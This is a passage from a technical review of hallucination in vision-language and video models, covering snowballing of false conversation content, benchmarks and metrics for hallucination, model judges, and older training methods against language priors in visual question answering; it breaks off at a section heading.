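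Attention weights are an imperfect measure of how much a model uses the video. The weights sum to 1, so the visual share tends to fall as text accumulates. If the input has 500 visual positions and 100 text positions, all weighted equally, the visual share is 83%. After 400 more text positions it is 50%, even though the weights are still equal. A weight also shows only how much of a vector the model takes in, and later layers may disregard it. Visual information can also arrive indirectly. When the model writes "box", the vector at that position may absorb what the box looks like, and a later word can get this information by attending to "box" instead of the frames.

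A better measure is how much the probabilities for the next word change when a researcher removes or replaces the video partway through an answer. Ren and colleagues make this kind of comparison, but they group answers by correctness and don't track how the effect changes over a long answer. A fair version would compare similar words, such as the names of newly introduced objects, because the video has little effect on a word like "of" anywhere in the answer.

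There may also be no single place in the network where text starts to dominate. *Tri-PvP* (2026), a study of models that receive text, images and audio, used simple classifiers to test whether a model's bias toward one type of input can be detected in its internal layers when the inputs conflict. In Gemma4, the classifiers' accuracy rose through the network and peaked in the middle-to-late layers, whereas in Qwen2.5 it was close to its final level within the first few layers. These results show where the bias can be detected, but it may arise elsewhere.

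### False statements earlier in the conversation

Most of the text in a video dialogue comes from the conversation itself. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some of that text is false. In a first experiment, they had three models describe still images, then asked about details the models had got wrong. For questions the models answered correctly when asked separately, more than 59% of the answers repeated the description's error when the description was in the conversation. This effect is called snowballing, in which later answers accept and build on an early error.

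For their main test, MMHalSnowball, Zhong and colleagues built 4,973 two-turn conversations. The first turn includes a description of a photograph, presented as the model's own reply, with a planted error such as calling a boy's blue trousers red. The user then asks what colour the trousers are. The researchers could keep this question the same and vary what came before it.

| What comes before or with the question | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V-7B |
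|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 71.8% |
| An unrelated question and answer | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| A true description | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| A false description | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| A false description, with an instruction to answer from the image | 13.4% | 13.8% |

An unrelated turn lowers LLaVA's accuracy by 6 points and a false description lowers it by 56, so the content of the earlier text matters far more here than its presence. LLaVA switched to the false description's answer on 78% of the questions it had answered correctly without a description. The rate was 99% when the description added an object that wasn't there and 57% when it misstated how objects relate to each other. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has a larger language model, did no better than the 7B version. GPT-4V's accuracy fell much less, from 60.5% to 52.0%, but it had refused about 12% of the questions when they came without a description,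 so its real drop may have been larger.

These results are stronger evidence than Ren and colleagues' encoder test that text overrides vision, because LLaVA could answer most of the questions from the image and yet adding one false description changed its answers.

Trusting the conversation can be reasonable, though, because true descriptions raise LLaVA's accuracy by 18 points. If a share r of descriptions are true, its accuracy with a description is 89.3r + 15.0(1 − r), which exceeds the 71.2% it gets without one when r is above about 0.76. A model that usually receives accurate descriptions therefore does better by following them, even if it fails badly when one is false.

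### Six-turn conversations

In *MM-Snowball* (June 2026), Jiang, Jiang and colleagues extended the test to longer conversations and newer models. Their benchmark has 4,992 six-turn dialogues about still images, and they tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. In turn 1, the user asks about something basic, such as what an object is, and in turn 2 about finer details and positions. In turn 3, the user asks a question that assumes something false, such as why the dog is running when the picture shows a cat. The user then refers to the dog as "it" in turn 4 and asks the model to draw a conclusion from the false claim in turn 5. In turn 6, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again.

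| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35% | 31.60% | 1.70% | 0.60% | 0.50% | 33.10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.65% | 34.00% | 51.45% | 13.85% | 5.05% | 72.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.95% | 38.95% | 46.70% | 51.85% | 49.35% | 77.80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05% | 37.45% | 61.25% | 59.45% | 65.15% | 76.35% |

GPT-5 also graded the answers, including its own. Its grades correlated above 0.85 with those of three human experts, and at turn 5 it scored Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 higher than itself.

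Kimi K2.5 does as well at turn 5 as at turn 1, so a false premise doesn't always lead to more errors. GPT-5 scores about 19 points lower at turn 5 than at turn 1, but its score hardly changes between turns 3 and 5, so its errors seem to persist without spreading to more dialogues. It answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly in 23% of dialogues, compared with the 12% expected if errors at the three turns were independent. GPT-5 therefore tends to make repeated errors in the same dialogues, either because it continues to accept the false claim or because some pictures are harder than others.

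Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, answers 51% of the turn 3 questions correctly, which usually means rejecting the false premise, but only 5% of the turn 5 questions. In at least 46% of dialogues, it was therefore right at turn 3 and wrong at turn 5. The benchmark also contains a scripted false reply for every turn, which may have replaced the model's own reply in the conversation. If it did, the model accepted an error it hadn't made; otherwise, it abandoned a correct answer after the user repeated the false claim. Either way, these failures didn't start with the model's own mistake at turn 3, so the benchmark partly measures deference to the conversation or the user.

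### What the recovery at turn 6 means

Accuracy rises sharply at turn 6 for every model in the table. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the false conversation suppressed the visual information without erasing it, and that the instruction to look again restored it. Accuracy could also have risen because the question was easier, or because the instruction implied that the earlier answers were wrong.

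Differences between the questions probably explain some of it. Nine of the 11 models score higher at turn 6 than at turn 1, when the user has not yet said anything to mislead them. Removing the influence of false text should at most return a model to its performance without that text, so the extra points must come from the question or its wording. Questions clearly vary in difficulty elsewhere in the benchmark. All 11 models lose between 19 and 30 points from turn 1 to turn 2, and Kimi K2.5 then regains most of its loss at turn 3, even though the text there is more misleading.

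Deference could explain some of the rest. People usually say "look again" when they think an answer is wrong. If a model has accepted the claim that there is a dog and the user then asks whether there really is one, the model can take back its answer without using the picture. The retraction will be correct because the dialogues are built around false claims.

LLaVA-1.5-7B appears in both benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. In the 2024 study, telling it to answer from the image lowered its accuracy from 15.0% to 13.4% on the same questions. In MM-Snowball, its accuracy rose from 0.5% to 33.1%, but the question changed along with the instruction. The new question is therefore more likely to explain this model's gain than renewed use of the image. However, the 2024 instruction didn't hint at an error, and the newer models may follow such instructions better.

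Suppression remains plausible because Zhong and colleagues showed that a false description can change answers a model would otherwise get right. But Jiang and colleagues' method for strengthening visual evidence during generation raises Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score at turn 5 only from 3.15% to 3.50%, which is weak support for their account.

Two further tests would help to separate the explanations. Asking the turn 6 question without the earlier conversation would show how easy the question is on its own. Replacing the picture of the cat with one of a running dog, while leaving the text unchanged, would show whether the model uses the picture. If it does, it should now confirm that there is a dog, whereas a model that defers to the user's doubt will still take back its claim that there is one.

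### From still images to video dialogue

Both benchmarks use still images, so their numbers don't measure snowballing in video dialogue. Jiang and colleagues list 14 earlier hallucination benchmarks for comparison, and the only one with video, AVHBench, uses separate yes-or-no questions with no conversation.

The training data for video dialogue may cause the same problem. In AVSD, every earlier answer comes from a person who watched the clip, so the history is seldom wrong. A model trained on it gets almost no examples of wrong answers that would teach it to check the history against the video, much like the two-input model whose text always pointed to the right answer. Once the model is in use, the history contains its own answers, some of which will be false.

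False statements are also harder to recognize in video than in a photograph, because an earlier answer can be true of one moment in a clip and conflict with the frames from another. The woman in the bedroom holds the box in one part of the clip and has thrown it away by the end. A model that rejected every answer that conflicted with the latest frames would reject true statements about the box, so it also has to identify which part of the clip each answer describes.

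## How hallucination is measured

To test whether a training loss reduces hallucination, researchers need a score that gets worse when a model states something the video does not show. The scores they borrowed from machine translation and image captioning do not do this, because they only compare an answer's wording with that of a human-written answer. Newer tests check what an answer claims, but a model can still do well on several of them without using the video.

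### Word overlap

BLEU-1 is the share of words in a model's answer that also occur in the human reference, multiplied by a penalty if the answer is shorter than the reference. For an answer of c words and a longer reference of r words, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c).

Suppose the reference is "no he is not wearing glasses" and a model answers "yes he is wearing glasses". Four of its five words match, and it is one word shorter than the reference:

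BLEU-1 = 4/5 × e^(1 − 6/5) = 0.8 × 0.819 = 0.65

Another model correctly answers "no". Its only word matches, but it is five words shorter than the reference:

BLEU-1 = 1/1 × e^(1 − 6/1) = 1 × 0.0067 = 0.007

The false answer scores almost 100 times as high as the correct one. The gap is usually smaller in practice because researchers compute BLEU from the total matches and lengths over a whole test set, where one short answer has little effect. Adding "no" as a second reference would raise the correct answer's score to 1, but the false answer would still get 0.65 because the formula doesn't account for whether two sentences contradict each other.

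Other overlap scores have the same fault. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, which here is "he is wearing glasses". METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. It gives more weight to the share of the reference that is matched than to the share of the answer, and lowers the score if the matches are scattered.

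| Answer | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes he is wearing glasses" (false) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| "no" (true) | 0.007 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

(The ROUGE-L figures weight precision and recall equally, and the METEOR figures use its original 2005 settings.)

CIDEr, the score reported in most of the dialogue challenge results, gives less weight to words and phrases that occur in many references. This may be a particular problem for yes-or-no questions, because "yes" and "no" determine whether the answer is true but get little weight, being among the most common words in such answers. A small difference in CIDEr between two systems is therefore weak evidence about which one hallucinates more.

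### Objects and yes-or-no questions

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for image captions in 2018, compares the objects a caption names with a list of the objects in the picture. It comes in two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = named objects that are not in the picture / all named objects

CHAIRₛ = captions that name at least one such object / all captions

If a caption names a woman, a bed, a box and a lamp, and the picture has no lamp, CHAIR counts one of the four named objects as a hallucination. CHAIR does not check actions, so the score would be the same if the caption wrongly said the woman was climbing into the box. A model can also improve its score by naming fewer objects, so CHAIR should be reported with a measure of coverage.

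Instead of captions, POPE (2023) uses questions such as "Is there a lamp in the picture?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The other half are about absent objects, chosen at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last group is the most relevant to language priors, since a model that has learned to associate bedrooms with lamps will tend to answer "yes" for a bedroom without one.

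A model that always says "yes" shows the limits of both methods. It names no objects, so CHAIR finds no hallucinations, and it gets 50% accuracy on POPE. Researchers often also report F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct (50%) with the share of present objects the model confirms (100%). The model's F1 is 67%, higher than the 50% it would get by guessing at random.

Paired questions remove this advantage. Each pair has one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

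| Strategy | Accuracy | F1 for "yes" | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Paired scores are usually lower than ordinary accuracy because the model must answer both questions in a pair correctly. A model that answers 80% of each kind of question correctly gets between 60% and 80% of the pairs right, depending on how often its errors fall in the same pairs.

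### Changing the question or changing the video

VideoHallucer, a 2024 benchmark, keeps the video the same within a pair and changes the question. For the bedroom clip, a pair might be "does the woman open the box?" and "does the woman open the box after she throws it?" *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) uses a version with 976 pairs about 948 videos, divided into five categories. Three cover misdescribed content: objects and their relations, the order and timing of events, and finer details. The other two cover claims that go beyond the video, which *CounterVid* (2026) describes as often driven by language priors.

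Gong and colleagues ran VideoHallucer on five open-weight systems. EVA, an agent that searches a video with tools, did best on the basic questions, at 88.25%, but got only 45.83% of the misleading questions and 39.08% of the pairs right. The plain vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 74.58% of the basic questions, 68.83% of the misleading ones and 49.58% of the pairs right. If the correct answers are "yes" to basic questions and "no" to misleading ones, EVA answered "yes" about 71% of the time when 50% would be right. VideoHallucer measures this bias with the "yes percentage difference", which *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2026) also describes.

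A model might still get a VideoHallucer pair right without the video, because the misleading question may sound less plausible than the basic one. In *VidHalluc*, Li, Im and Fazli (2024) prevent this for actions by keeping the question the same and changing the video. For example, they ask whether the main action is cleaning a sink, once with a video that shows it and once with a video that does not. A model that ignores the video and always gives the same answer to the same text gets every such pair wrong.

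The video pairs were selected using two image encoders. Each pair's similarity score had to be above 0.9 with CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text, and below 0.6 with DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone. Many video models use CLIP or a similar encoder, so these pairs are harder for them to distinguish visually. A model that answers "yes" for both videos may be relying on its language prior, or its encoder may have represented the two videos too similarly.

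The full benchmark has 5,002 videos and 9,295 questions, including tests of event order and changes of scene. For event order, the researchers join two consecutive clips and ask which action came first. They keep the clips in their original order, which means that general knowledge of how a recipe or a household task proceeds can often supply the answer. For scene changes, they join clips in both orders and include videos with no change. They also convert the correlation between a model's yes-or-no answers and the truth into a score:

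score = ((correlation + 1)/2)²

A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.25 because its answers have no correlation with the correct ones. Its ordinary accuracy on a balanced set would be 0.5.

### Unusual events and expected stories

EventHallusion, another 2024 benchmark, uses events that a model is likely to get wrong if it guesses from experience. Of its 397 videos, 109 show rare events throughout and 193 mix rare and common ones. The other 95 show common events, but their questions suggest something that does not happen. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* combines 409 yes-or-no answers and 302 free descriptions into one score, weighted by the number of each, so about 58% of the score comes from yes-or-no questions. The score could therefore improve even if the descriptions became no more reliable.

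*NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that arise when a model expects the events in a video to form a coherent story. It inserts a clip from another video at the start, middle or end of each of 1,000 videos. The inserted clip has high, medium or low similarity to the original, which gives nine versions of each video and 9,000 in total. Models describe the combined videos and answer paired questions about whether events occurred and in what order.

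A language model lists the events mentioned in each description and compares them with written annotations of the video. Lee and colleagues report the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated event and the average share of hallucinated events per description. These measures correspond to the two versions of CHAIR.

| Model | Descriptions with a false event | False share of events | Existence pairs right | Order pairs right | Plausible-event pairs right |
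|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2% | 9.7% | 68.6% | 59.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 13.6% | 70.3% | 14.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.5% | 24.7% | 93.7% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.9% | 27.8% | 68.5% | 48.6% | 38.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three kinds of yes-or-no question, but the share of false events in its descriptions is two and a half times as high. A model can reject a false event when asked about it and still include false events in its descriptions. Video dialogue answers are free text, so a training loss that improves yes-or-no scores may not improve those answers.

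The two description columns also show the effect of length. If a description mentions six events and each has an independent 9.7% chance of being false, 46% of descriptions will contain at least one false event, close to Gemini's 44.2%. A model that describes more events will therefore have a higher share of descriptions with a false event, even if its error rate per event is the same. GPT-4o's 14.8% on order pairs is below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often gave the same answer to both questions in a pair.

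The claim that expected stories cause these errors is less certain. In a controlled test, Lee and colleagues gave three models either eight frames of an original video or the same eight frames plus one frame from an inserted clip. Adding the frame raised the average share of false events by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points. That fits their explanation, but a single frame from an unrelated clip is also hard to describe correctly, and any mistakes about it count as false events.

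The evidence that models suppress the inserted clip has a more serious problem. LLaVA-NeXT-Video left out 68% of the inserted events when given the clip alone and 83% when the clip was part of the longer video. But it received eight frames of the clip in the first case and only one in the second, which could explain the difference. A fair comparison would use the same number of frames from the clip each time and vary only the surrounding video.

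### People and models as judges

Free answers contain claims that nobody wrote a question about, so a person or another model has to read them. Human judgment is the usual standard, but people often disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had three people mark the false parts of each of 20,000 answers about still images. On randomly chosen model answers, the annotators' agreement about whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two possible verdicts, this means two annotators agreed about 70% of the time. On answers in which writers had planted errors, two annotators agreed about 78% of the time.

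Some of the disagreement comes from claims that a picture neither proves nor rules out. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark "this is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere, but to accept that a street is in Paris if the Eiffel Tower is behind it.

They also tested Gemma3, with 27 billion parameters, as a judge that chose among five types of error and "no hallucination". They counted its choice as correct if it matched that of any of the three annotators. Even so, it was right on only 46–57% of answers from the five models, compared with 66% of the human-written ones. Stronger judges can do much better. In MM-Snowball, GPT-5's grades agreed closely with those of human experts.

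Judging a video is harder because the judge also has to find the right moment. In *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) gave 15 systems one true and one false statement for each question about a video. The statements differed in a single detail, and a system had to accept the true one and reject the false one.

| Judge | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Both right |
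|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.25% | 84.63% | 83.63% |
| GPT-5 | 83.63% | 92.75% | 79.50% |
| FIFA | 44.25% | 88.88% | 34.63% |
| EMScore | 66.63% | 37.13% | 6.50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 72.38% | 25.63% | 2.13% |

FIFA, which breaks an answer into separate facts and checks each one, is the best of the four methods designed specifically to measure hallucination. EMScore measures how similar a text is to the video. A true and a false statement that differ in one detail get nearly the same similarity score, and judging from the figures, EMScore gave both the same verdict about 91% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT-Video accepted both statements as true in 70% of cases. Gemini-3-Flash, the best judge, was still weak on some kinds of error, and got 55.77% of the pairs about actions in captions right.

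The kind of mistake a judge makes matters when researchers compare two versions of a model. Suppose a new training loss cuts the share of false statements from 20% to 10%. GPT-5 rejects 92.75% of false statements but also 16.37% of true ones, so with these error rates it would report

before: 0.20 × 0.9275 + 0.80 × 0.1637 = 32%

after: 0.10 × 0.9275 + 0.90 × 0.1637 = 24%

The judge's errors make a reduction by half in the hallucination rate look like a reduction by a quarter. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the reported rate would fall from 18% to 10%, which is much closer to the true reduction. Both judges may do better on ordinary answers, which probably contain more obvious errors than these adversarial pairs. But readers can't correct for a judge's errors if a paper reports only its verdicts.

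Results also depend on whether a judge rates whole answers or separate claims. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini's long answers about still images looked worse when scored whole. When the answers were split into claims, Gemini was not substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT. The whole-answer score can also count an unanticipated error as correct, because it compares answers with a list of known wrong ones, and the average question has fewer than one listed.

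### Marking the false words

Judging an answer as a whole does not show which words are false. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to estimate, for every character of an answer, the probability that it belongs to a hallucination. They also had to label each error as an invention, a mischaracterization, misread text, a miscount or something else. The competition used Mickus and colleagues' still-image data in Chinese, English, French and Italian.

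One of its scores is intersection over union, the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark "black glasses" and the system marks only "glasses", the score is 7/13, or 0.54. The best systems averaged 0.51 across the four languages. They averaged 0.58 on the correlation between their probabilities and the annotators', and 0.46 when the type of error also had to match.

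Differences between the leading systems were mostly too small to rank them. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test answers, the top system in English could have finished from first to tenth. Systems marked no errors in 31–46% of answers, while annotators marked none in only 16–26%. An answer that both leave unmarked gets a full score, so a system's average score can reflect both how precisely it marks errors and how often it gets credit for marking none.

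Labels on individual words or phrases would be useful in video dialogue. In "no, he is sitting by the window", an annotator could mark "by the window" as false and leave the correct "no" alone. But annotators would also need to record which part of the clip each claim refers to.

### Keeping the text and changing the visual input

A researcher can test whether an answer came from the video by keeping the text fixed and replacing the video with one that requires a different answer. These checks on an answer's content don't show where the answer came from, and neither does a text-only test.

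VidHalluc asks the same action question about two real videos. HallusionBench, an earlier test, reverses the frames of short clips and asks whether the original description of events still applies. A model that relies on the description's plausibility, or on the objects alone, will accept the description for both versions. BEAF, a still-image test from 2024, edits an object out of a photograph and repeats the question about it. It labels answers that stay the same "stubbornness."

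Gong and colleagues tested three systems on 2,522 questions about videos with a median length of 26 minutes, in which the relevant evidence typically lasted 10 seconds. When the systems received a random segment of the same length instead of the relevant one, their accuracy fell from 47–49% to 29–31%. At least 17 of every 100 questions therefore depended on getting the right segment. The remaining correct answers may have come from text, luck or other parts of the video, which often show the same people and places.

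In the same study, wrong evidence lowered accuracy more than missing evidence did. Removing 75% of the frames from the right segment had little effect, while replacing them with other frames from the same video caused a clearer drop. A test that only removes frames can therefore miss errors that a model makes when it uses frames from the wrong moment.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, apply a similar method to questions about several still images. They keep the prompt and the number, order and size of the images the same, and turn some or all of the images grey. To see how much of the benefit comes from a single image, they compute a recovery ratio:

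ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with none)

If a model gets 40% with every image grey, 47% with one visible and 80% with all of them visible, ρ is (47 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.18. The median ρ across 23 models was also 0.18 on questions that Cho and colleagues had checked and found to need more than one image. On questions they had removed because one image or the text was enough, the median was 0.78. The results were similar (0.14 and 0.65) when Cho and colleagues used images from other questions instead of grey rectangles, which are unusual inputs and might confuse a model.

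The audit covered 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks, and 24.2% of them could be answered from one image or the text alone. Models also took this shortcut on questions that needed several images. On those questions, 75–85% of three models' wrong answers matched an answer the same model gave when it had only one image, compared with 46–53% for a wrong option picked at random. A text-only test would miss this problem because the model uses some visual evidence, but too little. Similarly, a video model might answer from one frame of the woman holding the box without checking what she does with it.

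### False content, accuracy and dependence on the video

Accuracy, freedom from false content and dependence on the video don't always go together, and accurate guesses from text are only one example. Suppose a clip shows a man without glasses sitting on a sofa, and the question is whether he wears glasses. The answer "no, he is standing by the window" is accurate about the glasses but wrong about what he is doing. "I can't tell" contains nothing false but doesn't answer the question. A model that answers "yes" because it mistakes a shadow for a glasses frame depends on the video but is wrong.

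In *TOC-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models keep track of objects over time, Grok-4.3 and Kimi-K2.6 do better on hallucination questions than their overall accuracy would suggest.

A shortcut penalty is meant to reduce hallucination by making the model rely more on the video. Testing whether it does requires at least two measurements, one of whether the claims in free-form answers are true and one of how answers change when the video changes. The first isn't enough on its own because hallucination could also fall if the model gave shorter answers or refused more often.

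| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Result from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Wording that differs from a human answer | Whether the answer is true | None that measures hallucination |
| Objects or events in descriptions (CHAIR, NOAH) | Named things that are not in the annotations | Errors of other kinds, and true things the annotations omit | Gemini 2.5 Flash: a false event in 44.2% of descriptions |
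| Single yes-or-no questions (POPE) | Acceptance of absent things | A bias towards "yes", and false claims in longer answers | Qwen3-VL-8B: 23.4% hallucinated on still images (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Two questions about one video (VideoHallucer) | Acceptance of false claims, including from a bias towards "yes" | Correct answers guessed from the wording | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 49.58% of pairs right |
| Model judges | False claims in free answers | Errors the judge shares or cannot see | Gemini-3-Flash: 83.63% of statement pairs right |
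| Marked words (SHROOM-Visions) | Which part of an answer is false | Whether correct words came from the image | Best systems: average overlap of 0.51 on still images |
| Same question, different video segment | Whether accuracy depends on the right evidence | False claims beyond the answer itself | Three systems: 17–18 points lower with a random segment |
| Same question, some images hidden (ASTERISM) | Reliance on one image when several are needed | Whether the model understood the images it used | Best proprietary model: 68% on the hardest questions with all images |

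## Training against a text-only model

The oldest shortcut penalties date from 2018 to 2020 and were designed for single questions about still images. Researchers train a second model alongside the main one and give it only the question. If the second model can predict the answer, the example contains a text shortcut, and the training method changes what the main model learns from that example.

The usual test for these methods was VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a 2018 benchmark. It divides VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs, differently, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For questions that start with "what sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. UpDn, a standard model of the time, scores 63.5% on VQA v2 but only 39.7% on VQA-CP.

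### Hiding the answer from an adversary

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, set two networks against each other. The main model encodes the question as a vector g(q) and the image as a vector h(v), and answers from both. The second network, the adversary, tries to predict the answer from g(q) alone. For a recorded answer a, the two losses are

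main loss = −log p(a | h(v), g(q))

adversary's loss = −log p′(a | g(q))

Training adjusts the adversary to lower its own loss. It adjusts the question encoder g to lower

main loss − λ × adversary's loss

so the encoder benefits when the adversary does badly. Since the adversary keeps learning, the encoder can succeed only by removing information about likely answers from g(q).

The main model needs much of the same information as the adversary. Any vector that identifies a question as asking about a banana's colour also lets the adversary answer "yellow". With SAN, an older model than UpDn, accuracy on VQA-CP started to fall when λ passed about 0.2 and was far lower by 0.35. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a strong penalty removes even the information that a "what colour" question needs a colour as its answer. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and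 Belinkov, 2019) shows a model trained this way answering "beach" to a question that called for an animal.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues added a second term to limit this damage. It uses entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers and low when most of the probability is on a few. The term trains the encoder to raise the adversary's entropy and lower that of the main model, which has the image. The adversary alone raised SAN's accuracy on VQA-CP from 25.0% to 27.2%, and the two terms together raised it to 33.3%.

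### Changing the loss on each question

Two methods from 2019 put the text-only model's predictions into the loss instead. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the text-only model first and then keep it fixed. If it gives an answer the probability b(a) and the main model gives it p(a), training uses the combined probability

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a)^g

and the loss is −log p̂ for the recorded answer. With g = 1, this is a plain product of the two predictions. In the version called Learned-Mixin, the main model computes g for each example, which lets it decide how far to trust the text-only model. After training, the researchers discard the text-only model and use p alone.

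Suppose that for any question about a banana's colour, the text-only model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, while the main model gives each 0.5. The question is easy when the banana in the video is yellow and hard when it is green.

| Weight on the text-only model | Loss, yellow banana | Loss, green banana | Gradient, yellow | Gradient, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 (ordinary training) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
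| g = 1 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| g = 2 | 0.01 | 4.41 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The gradient columns give 1 − p̂, the size of the gradient with respect to the main model's score for the correct answer. With g = 1, this gradient is nine times as large for a green banana as for a yellow one. Learning that bananas are usually yellow would also do little to reduce the loss, because the text-only model already supplies that information.

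*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) does something similar with a mask. A text-only branch computes a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the method multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers before converting the results to probabilities. In the paper's example, the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 for a yellow banana and rises from 0.69 to 1.20 for a green one. The branch trains alongside the main model and is removed after training.

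Training pushes p̂ towards the true probability given both text and image. By Bayes' rule, if b is the language prior, the main model should learn the other factor in the product, the visual evidence by itself. In the earlier glasses example, it would learn to answer 86% instead of 60%. This can help if the answer frequencies change after training, but not if they stay the same.

The plain product raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP only from 39.2% to 39.9%, whereas Learned-Mixin reached 48.7%. One possible reason is that the main model can learn to cancel out the text-only one. Clark and colleagues observed this on a synthetic text task with three labels, where the main model gave the label favoured by the shortcut a probability of 22.5%, rather than the 33% an unbiased model would give.

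Learned-Mixin has the opposite weakness, because the main model can set g to zero and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the text-only model influential, which raised accuracy to 52.1%. They acknowledge choosing the penalty's strength on the test set. They also warn that the method shrinks the effective training data, since the main model learns little from examples the text-only model answers correctly.

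### Subtracting the question's own effect

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Counterfactual VQA* that discarding the text-only branch after training loses useful context along with the bias. For example, the words "what colour" should still narrow the answers to colours. Their method keeps the branch and subtracts its contribution when the model answers.

They divide an answer's score Z into contributions from the question q, the image v and the knowledge k that the model gets by combining the two. The total effect of the inputs is the score with all three, minus the score with none. The direct effect of the question is the score with the question alone, again minus the score with none. Subtracting the second from the first gives

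Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*)

where the asterisks mark blank inputs. A blank input contributes the same constant c to every answer. Applied to RUBi, the formula becomes

(main score − c) × mask

which measures how far the image raises an answer above the blank level, scaled by how plausible the question makes that answer. The scores below are invented, for a picture of a green banana in a bowl, with c = 1.

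| Answer | Main score | Mask | Main score × mask | (Main score − 1) × mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Green | 3.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Bowl | 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The main score alone ranks "bowl" highest, which isn't a colour. Multiplying by the mask rules out "bowl" but favours "yellow", and the subtraction then gives "green". Adding the subtraction to RUBi raised its accuracy on VQA-CP from 47.1% to 54.7% with one extra learned parameter.

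Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of blank. The best version of Niu and colleagues' own model scored 55.1% on VQA-CP with a constant blank, but 38.1% when the blank was the training frequencies of the answers. That is slightly below the 38.5% of the model without any correction.

### Results on VQA-CP and on ordinary data

Niu and colleagues compare the methods on the same base model, UpDn. In the table, "other" questions are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

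| Method | VQA-CP, all | VQA-CP, yes/no | VQA-CP, other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 42.3% | 46.1% | 63.5% |
| Adversary and entropy term | 41.2% | 65.5% | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| RUBi | 44.2% | 67.1% | 39.6% | not reported |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.8% | 72.8% | 45.6% | 63.3% |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 52.0% | 72.6% | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Counterfactual VQA | 53.6% | 91.2% | 45.0% | 63.5% |

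Most of the improvement comes from yes-or-no questions. On "other" questions, which are much harder to guess, only Learned-Mixin with the penalty beats the uncorrected model, by about one point. It also loses seven points on ordinary data.

The 91.2% accuracy on yes-or-no questions in VQA-CP is suspiciously high, because the same method scores 82.5% on yes-or-no questions in VQA v2, which is balanced. A method that only stopped relying on the training frequencies should do about as well on both datasets. The most likely explanation is that subtraction overcorrects and pushes the model towards whichever answer was rare in training, which is usually the correct answer in VQA-CP.

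Cadene and colleagues also tested whether RUBi changes which parts of an image a model attends to, by measuring how well its attention matched the parts that people considered relevant. On this scale, random attention scores 0 and people score 0.623. RUBi raised the score of their own base model from 0.431 to 0.443 and lowered UpDn's from 0.449 to 0.446. These scores don't show that RUBi made either model use the image much more.

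### Exploiting the reversal

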